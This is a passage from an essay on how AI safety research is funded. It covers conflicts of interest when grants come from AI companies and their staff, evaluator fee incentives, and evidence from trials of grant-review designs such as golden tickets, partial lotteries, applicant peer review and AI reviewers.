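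The companies also fund safety research directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as backers of a fund of more than $10 million, alongside Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. At first, a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the money and provided a buffer between the companies and the grants. That buffer depended on Meridian, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which those four companies founded, then took over the management.

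Companies can also write their interests into a fund's eligibility rules. Mercor, which sells AI training data, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Small startups can apply only if they don't sell AI training data. This rule keeps Mercor from subsidising its competitors, though it may do little harm to safety research.

Company staff have more influence in regranting. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ethan Perez of Anthropic directed about $560,000 (28%) of the roughly $2 million that Manifund's regrantors gave between April 2025 and June 2026. Any funder would want their expert advice, and nobody has shown that their employers told them what to fund. The more likely problem is that people who work at a company tend to think its approach to safety is sensible. They may prefer to fund research the company could use, or researchers it might hire, rather than a campaign to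 stop its next model.

Manifund's public list at least lets a sceptic look for that pattern. Regrantors from outside the companies made most of the grants. SFF's Speculators have about $20 million to direct, roughly ten times what Manifund's regrantors gave in that period, and outsiders can't count how many Speculators work for AI companies.

Anthropic's employees will matter more as donors after the company's listing. Suppose an employee has pledged $10 million in shares to charity, and a $100,000 grant would help to pass a law that lowers the company's value by 1%. If the law passes, the pledged shares lose $100,000 in value, on top of the money spent on the grant. The employee had already given up the shares, but that $100,000 could have funded other projects they care about. A charity can avoid this conflict by selling donated shares as soon as it can. One that holds them has a financial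 reason to want such laws to fail.

Coefficient has tried to remove such an interest from its own investments. On 22 October 2026 it said that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient's funding of AI policy doesn't depend on the value of companies the policy could affect. The charity reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

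This is a costly and convincing step, because Coefficient gives up the profit and the malaria charity has no say in AI policy. But "by default" allows exceptions, and the policy as Manifund describes it covers Coefficient's own investments, not the rest of its donors' wealth. Coefficient is also looking for new donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and many of the people who can now afford to give that much have jobs in AI.

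Astralis goes further and takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, or governments and political parties active in AI policy. It has well over a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates, and it expected to mobilise about $100 million in 2026. So a funder can refuse company money and still be large. But Astralis raised that sum before most Anthropic employees could sell their shares, so refusing such money will cost it more from now on.

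But a newcomer gains little from this independence, since Astralis takes no unsolicited requests and publishes no totals on its site. Astralis is well protected against capture by AI companies, but no better protected than other closed funders against capture by its own insiders. Manifund is nearly the reverse, because its decisions are public but it has no such ban on company staff.

Stan describes a case where independence from AI companies matters a great deal. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that Coefficient funds, investigated a security breach in which OpenAI's agents got into the AI platform Hugging Face. A group that depended on OpenAI for money could hardly have done that credibly. Redwood would have the same difficulty investigating Coefficient.

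### Evaluators who earn 2%

Lightcone Commons charges donors 5% on top of their grants. Evaluators share 2% according to how much money they direct, and the platform keeps 3%. If the full rate applied to all of the first round's $45 million, the fifteen evaluators would earn $900,000, an average of $60,000 each. The real figure will be lower, because large donors pay a reduced rate, evaluators may not direct all of the money, and the platform waived both fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution.

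Paying evaluators is reasonable, because good evaluators have other work and SFF's experience suggests that thirty hours isn't enough to do the job well. But the fee depends on how much money an evaluator attracts, not on how well the projects turn out. Donors choose whom to follow, so an evaluator can earn more by recommending what rich donors already like. An evaluator who advises a donor to wait a year for better projects earns nothing from that advice.

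An evaluator earns the same 2% whether a grant goes to a friend or a stranger, so the fee doesn't reward favouring any particular applicant. It encourages capture by donors more than by insiders. Donors can drop an evaluator whose advice turns out to be bad, although they may need years to find out. A fixed payment for each round would pay for the work without rewarding popularity, and a donor could hold back part of it until the first results came in.

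The platform's own position is more awkward because Habryka selects most of the evaluators and is one himself. He also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which receives the platform's fee and raises donations from people in the same field. Donors who distrust his recommendations can follow another evaluator's, but the public can't check his unless he publishes them.

### When a conflict is public

Publication confirms some of these suspicions. Anyone can read on Manifund that Dan Hendrycks directed $250,000 to a publication run by his own organisation, and the LTFF disclosed in its write-ups that Alex Zhu had recommended a grant to a former business partner. Both grants went ahead, and readers who objected could only complain or give their own money to someone else.

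The same thing happened at the Swedish council on a larger scale. The whole profession could read about its favouritism in 1997, yet it persisted in 2004. Exposure gives a funder a reason to change, but someone with power over the money still has to act.

People who depend on that money can't easily press the point. The evaluator who criticised SFF expressed deep gratitude to its funders in the second sentence of the post. One commenter replied that the post had damaged SFF's reputation and that a private note might have been better. Another evaluator from the same round agreed with the criticism but left out their biggest concern, because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled its policy in September.

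The request may have been reasonable, since SFF was still working out its rules. Another commenter gave SFF credit for the post and couldn't recall another grantmaker publicly explaining why their own foundation was doing a poor job. SFF had asked these critics to help as evaluators. An applicant with three months of savings and a proposal in the next round has much more to lose by complaining, so a funder that hears no complaints from its applicants learns very little about whether they think it is fair.

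## Trials of mixed designs

Since 2013, science funders have tested processes that keep reviewers apart until they have scored applications, hide applicants' names, let one reviewer overrule the rest, or choose between closely ranked applications by lottery. Many of the grants are about the size of early-stage safety grants, from £10,000 to a few hundred thousand dollars. Few of the trials have tracked what the winners later achieved.

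### Private scores first, publication later

In the simplest mixed design, each reviewer records a score before seeing anyone else's opinion, and the funder publishes the scores and reasons after the decision. Funders have often tried the first step, independent scoring. The closest example of the whole design is at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where three to five reviewers score each paper individually and the conference publishes the scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Wang (2026) used this data in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* to track what happened to thousands of rejected papers. But the data had no revision history, so Wang couldn't tell what reviewers thought of a paper before they discussed it.

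In a recent trial, the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder separate from the carmaker, asked reviewers to score each proposal and also to predict the average score that others would give it. Stafford (2025), who studies such trials at the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports that the predictions were close on average. A reviewer who gives a proposal 9 and predicts an average of 5 tells the funder, without any discussion, that they see something others will probably miss.

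Leaving names off published reviews does little to hide who wrote them when the panel is small. If a round has three well-known judges, readers have only three people to guess from. The funder could instead publish the scores with a joint summary and send detailed criticism only to the applicant, but outsiders would then learn less about each judge.

### Anonymous applications

The Villum Experiment, run by a private Danish foundation, hides applicants' names until late in the process. According to Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), applicants submit an anonymous proposal and budget, and a separate CV. Three members of a 21-person panel rate each proposal independently. After the foundation ranks the proposals, its staff and a working group read the CVs. They can disqualify an applicant but can't move anyone up the list.

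*Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) examined 2,041 applications to the programme. It still found a small gap between men's and women's success rates, mostly in the life sciences. The gap disappeared after adjusting for differences in field and experience. Hiding names can stop reviewers from favouring one group, but it can't remove those differences among the people who apply.

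In a Dutch experiment, half of the panellists in a competition for €800,000 early-career awards saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. RoRI's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) reports no detectable difference between the two groups' rankings. This counts against long application forms under either of two possible explanations. The panellists may have judged mainly by the CVs, in which case hiding CVs would change many decisions, or a paragraph may be enough to judge an idea.

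Safety funders would find anonymity harder. A public page with the applicant's name would reveal who they are, and reviewers in a small field will recognise some projects even without a name. Past work may also be most of the evidence about an applicant who is changing careers. A funder could still have reviewers score an anonymous summary before they open the full application.

### Golden tickets

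Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of 10, and the funder can pay for one.

| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 |
| Proposal B | 10, 9, 3, 3, 2 | 5.4 |

A funder that goes by the average score pays for A, even though no reviewer is enthusiastic about it. If each reviewer also has a golden ticket, the one who gave B a 10 can fund it over the objections of the three who disliked it. The S-process also lets one enthusiast prevail, but each evaluator can do so repeatedly until their share of the money runs out, while a reviewer can use a golden ticket only once per round.

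Since 2017, the Villum Experiment has given each reviewer a ticket to award to a proposal, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. Feliciani's *Wildcard in the review panel* reports that the Volkswagen Foundation also uses tickets in some of its calls.

Feliciani describes a dilemma about when reviewers should use their tickets. Reviewers who use them before seeing other scores may waste them on proposals that would have won anyway. Those who wait until after the discussion can avoid this, but may become reluctant to back their favourite when they learn that everyone else dislikes it. A funder could avoid both problems by asking each reviewer for a short private list of favourites at the start. After the scores come in, the ticket would go to the first proposal on the list whose average score was too low for funding.

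Wang tested whether one reviewer's enthusiasm is worth acting on, using 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. For each year, Wang ranked the rejected papers by several rules and selected the top ones, up to a tenth of the number ICLR had accepted. The table compares the selected papers' citations after two years with those of rejected papers chosen at random.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Citation percentile, compared with a random draw |
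|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 points higher |
| Highest single score | 5.6 points higher |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 points higher (could be chance) |
| One unusually strong supporter | 1.1 points lower (could be chance) |

The highest single score did well only because papers with one very high score tend to have good averages too. When Wang adjusted for the average, the advantage disappeared. Proposal B would rank high for disagreement but not for having a lone supporter, since its top two scores are only a point apart. Neither rule did clearly better than chance. On this evidence, a funder with money for three more grants should give it to the next three proposals on the list.

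But these tickets were simulated. A real reviewer has only one, and may use it because of something they know about the work that their score doesn't reflect. Wang could find citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and compared average results, whereas supporters of golden tickets hope for a rare major success. The papers were also finished work rather than proposals. The Villum Foundation has years of grants made with real tickets and could follow them up, but the published study of its decisive votes relies on interviews and surveys about risk.

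### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners from the rest. Some funders draw only among proposals that are nearly tied. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a ballot for its small Explorer Grants since 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots to break ties, as SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias* notes.

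In 2022, the British Academy began choosing the winners of its £10,000 research grants by lottery from applications that academics had judged good enough. Its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports a more ethnically and institutionally diverse group of winners. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that by January 2025, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. Rejected applicants also accepted the result more readily. When more people from a group apply, more of them usually win under any selection rule, so part of the change may have come from who applied rather than from the draw. That is still a good result for a funder looking for unknown people, because some of them would otherwise never have applied.

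Austria has the best evidence on how a lottery affects the research itself. Its 1000 Ideas programme gives €50,000 to €175,000 for risky projects, using anonymous applications, a jury and a draw among the proposals the jury considers fundable. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports on an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis. Winning depended less on an applicant's past citations and more on signs of novelty than it did for the Austrian Science Fund's ordinary grants. The funded projects' own citations also varied more, and about a quarter of the winners said they had failed to reach their original goals. Vingre credits the lottery with changing which proposals win, but the programme's anonymity or its message that failure was acceptable could also have produced the difference.

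The UK Metascience Unit is a government team that runs experiments on research funding. Its report *A year in metascience (2025)* concludes from simulations and trials that the evidence is too weak to call partial lotteries highly effective. Coe explains one objection to lotteries in *Metascience comes of age*. If one proposal scores 0.2 points above another, reviewers saw some difference between them, and a funder that ignores that gap has no obvious reason to count larger ones. Wang's results partly support this, since average scores did better than a random draw. But Wang drew from all the rejected papers, including poor ones, while a funder would draw only among proposals near the funding cutoff, where scores are least informative.

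A lottery also lets a funder learn what its grants achieved, because the winners and losers differ only by luck and the funder can follow both groups. This would take more than one small round. If the funder drew 10 winners from 68 applicants, and two years later 40% of the winners and 20% of the losers were working in AI safety, the gap could easily be due to chance. After a dozen such rounds, a gap half that size would begin to be distinguishable from chance.

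### Applicants who review each other

In distributed peer review, applicants review one another's proposals. Astronomers developed it to allocate telescope time. It solves the shortage of reviewers because every new application adds a reviewer.

The Volkswagen Foundation tested review by applicants against an ordinary panel on the same 140 proposals, in a call for unconventional humanities research. Each of the 323 applicants reviewed four or five proposals, so each proposal got about ten reviews. Ten proposals won on the applicants' scores, and the panel picked 11. Only three proposals won under both methods, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. The foundation funded all 18 winners.

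The applicants needed about six weeks, whereas the panel and staff needed 13 or 14. The applicants spent 1,763 hours in total, compared with 279 for the panel and staff, but that was about five and a half hours per applicant. In *Applicants as reviewers*, Anna Butters and colleagues report that when they simulated the process again with different samples of reviews, only about 5.5 of the ten winners kept their grants on average.

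It is unclear how noisy the scores were. *Applicants as reviewers* attributes about 9% of the variation to differences between proposals and 20% to differences between reviewers, but Stafford's slides on the same trial roughly reverse these figures. An average of ten reviews would have a reliability of about 0.5 using the paper's figures and 0.7 using the slides'. The UK Metascience Unit's own trial, on fellowships for studying how AI is changing science, supports the higher number. It found a reliability of 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. It also took 53% to 65% less time than a typical call.

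Applicants who review other applications may mark down their rivals. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has rules against this in *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026). It splits applications into two pools, and applicants in each pool review only applications in the other. If the funder ranks each pool separately and fixes each pool's share of the money in advance, a harsh score can't help the person who gives it. No two applicants review each other, and moderators can reject the application of anyone who gives low scores without good reasons.

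Random assignment also makes it hard for applicants to arrange for friends to review their proposals. If 438 applicants split into two equal pools and each reviews eight proposals from the other pool, a friend in that pool has less than a 4% chance of being assigned yours. Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review* found no sign of strategic scoring in the Volkswagen trial, although the rules could in theory have been gamed. Some interviewees were still uneasy about strategic scoring.

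Distributed review doesn't protect unusual ideas from being averaged out. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) modelled a pilot of applicant review at the US National Science Foundation and found that it hurt controversial proposals of high quality and helped those of low quality. If most applicants to a safety round favour one research approach, they will probably also judge other approaches by its standards.

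About two-thirds of applicants surveyed in the UK trial disagreed that the method would find appropriate reviewers for their work, according to Coe. UKRI is nevertheless expanding its use of the method. One of its councils, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), will use it in January 2027 for ideas too undeveloped for ordinary grants. If NERC can't find six applicants to review a proposal, it will use traditional review instead (NERC, 2026).

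### AI systems as reviewers

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, has published one of the few tests of AI on real grant applications. Several AI agents wrote background reports on each proposal, including a literature review. Another agent then compared the proposals in more than a thousand pairs, and a formula used to rate chess players turned the results into a ranking.

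*Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that Stanford Impact Labs tested an AI system on more than 200 past applications and found it as good as the lab's generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals the lab went on to fund. In a live round, ranking the whole pool with the system took two days and cost about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. Staff also showed the AI reports to decision-makers before they settled the shortlist, and the reports included points about borderline proposals that the human reviewers had missed.

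The backtest measured how often the AI system picked projects the lab had funded, so it doesn't show that the system chose better projects, or even equally good ones. The lab could fund only what its generalists had shortlisted. If they had overlooked an excellent proposal in 2023 and the AI system ranked it first, the backtest would have counted that as a mistake. A system that overlooked the same proposals as the generalists would have scored very well. To learn more, the lab would have to follow the rejected applicants, or fund some projects that only the AI system ranked highly and compare the results.

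UKRI plans a similar test with the Metascience Unit, comparing AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. It will have the same weakness unless someone also looks at what the applicants later achieved. UKRI has also funded a project on whether language models could reject weak proposals, write reviews or combine other people's reviews, according to its *Data for Metascience Successful Projects* (2025).

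A bigger danger arises when many funders use the same model. Suppose a strange but excellent proposal goes to ten funders, each with a human reviewer who has an independent 80% chance of rejecting it. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Then suppose they all switch to one AI model that has a 60% chance of rejecting such a proposal and gives every funder the same answer. The chance that all ten reject it rises to 60%, even though each funder now has a better reviewer.

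Applicants could also revise their drafts until that model rated them highly, and then submit them to every funder. Funders can reduce both problems by using different models and instructions, and by having people read a sample of the applications the AI system ranks low.

Confidentiality limits how closed funders can use AI to review applications. NERC bars its reviewers from using generative AI, and UKRI's AI call allows it only for polishing the language of a review. If applications were public, any donor could use several models to review them and publish where the reviews differ.

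AI may be more useful for sorting proposals than for choosing which to fund. Boudreau, whose review of 52 experiments also finds that people are better at filtering than at fine ranking, suggests studying automated filtering. Language models can also help match proposals to reviewers. In *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders*, Stafford (2026) describes a test of this at a 2025 conference on the study of science. The test compared a model's matches with 1,323 judgments by reviewers of how well suited they were to a submission. The model's scores predicted those judgments, and Stafford thinks such matching may improve on matching by hand.

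### What a $1 million safety round could adopt

The costs below assume a round like grantmaking.ai's in summer 2026, with three reviewers, 581 applications, 438 left after screening, 91 endorsements and 33 grants averaging about $30,000. The times per task are guesses.

| Design | What the round would do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private scores first | Reviewers record a score before opening the comments, and the team publishes it after the decision | About 22 hours, at a minute per score |
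| Golden tickets | Each reviewer can fund one project alone | At most $150,000 of the existing budget |
| Anonymous first reading | Applicants add a short summary without their names | About 290 hours of applicants' time, at half an hour each |
| Partial lottery | Reviewers choose 23 projects, and the team draws ten more from the other 68 endorsed | Almost nothing to run, but about $300,000 no longer follows the reviewers' ranking |
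| Distributed review | Each of the 438 applicants reviews eight others | About 880 hours of applicants' time, or two hours each, plus moderators |
| AI second reader | A system reports on every application | About $1,700 at Stanford's price per application, plus time to read the reports |

A team could start using private scores immediately. It could add golden tickets in the same round, provided someone checks each ticketed project for possible harm. A lottery is just as easy to run, but it makes sense only if the reviewers admit they can't tell the final candidates apart.

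Distributed review needs more preparation. Applicants would have to agree to it before applying, and the team would have to keep proposals with sensitive content, biological or otherwise, out of the pool. Most applicants would do two hours' work and get no money, though each would receive about eight reviews, far more than most rejected applicants get now.

The AI second reader would be most useful on the 143 applications that the summer round screened out. If the system ranked those and a person reread the top 20 for fifteen minutes each, the team would spend five hours checking whether it had rejected any good applicants.
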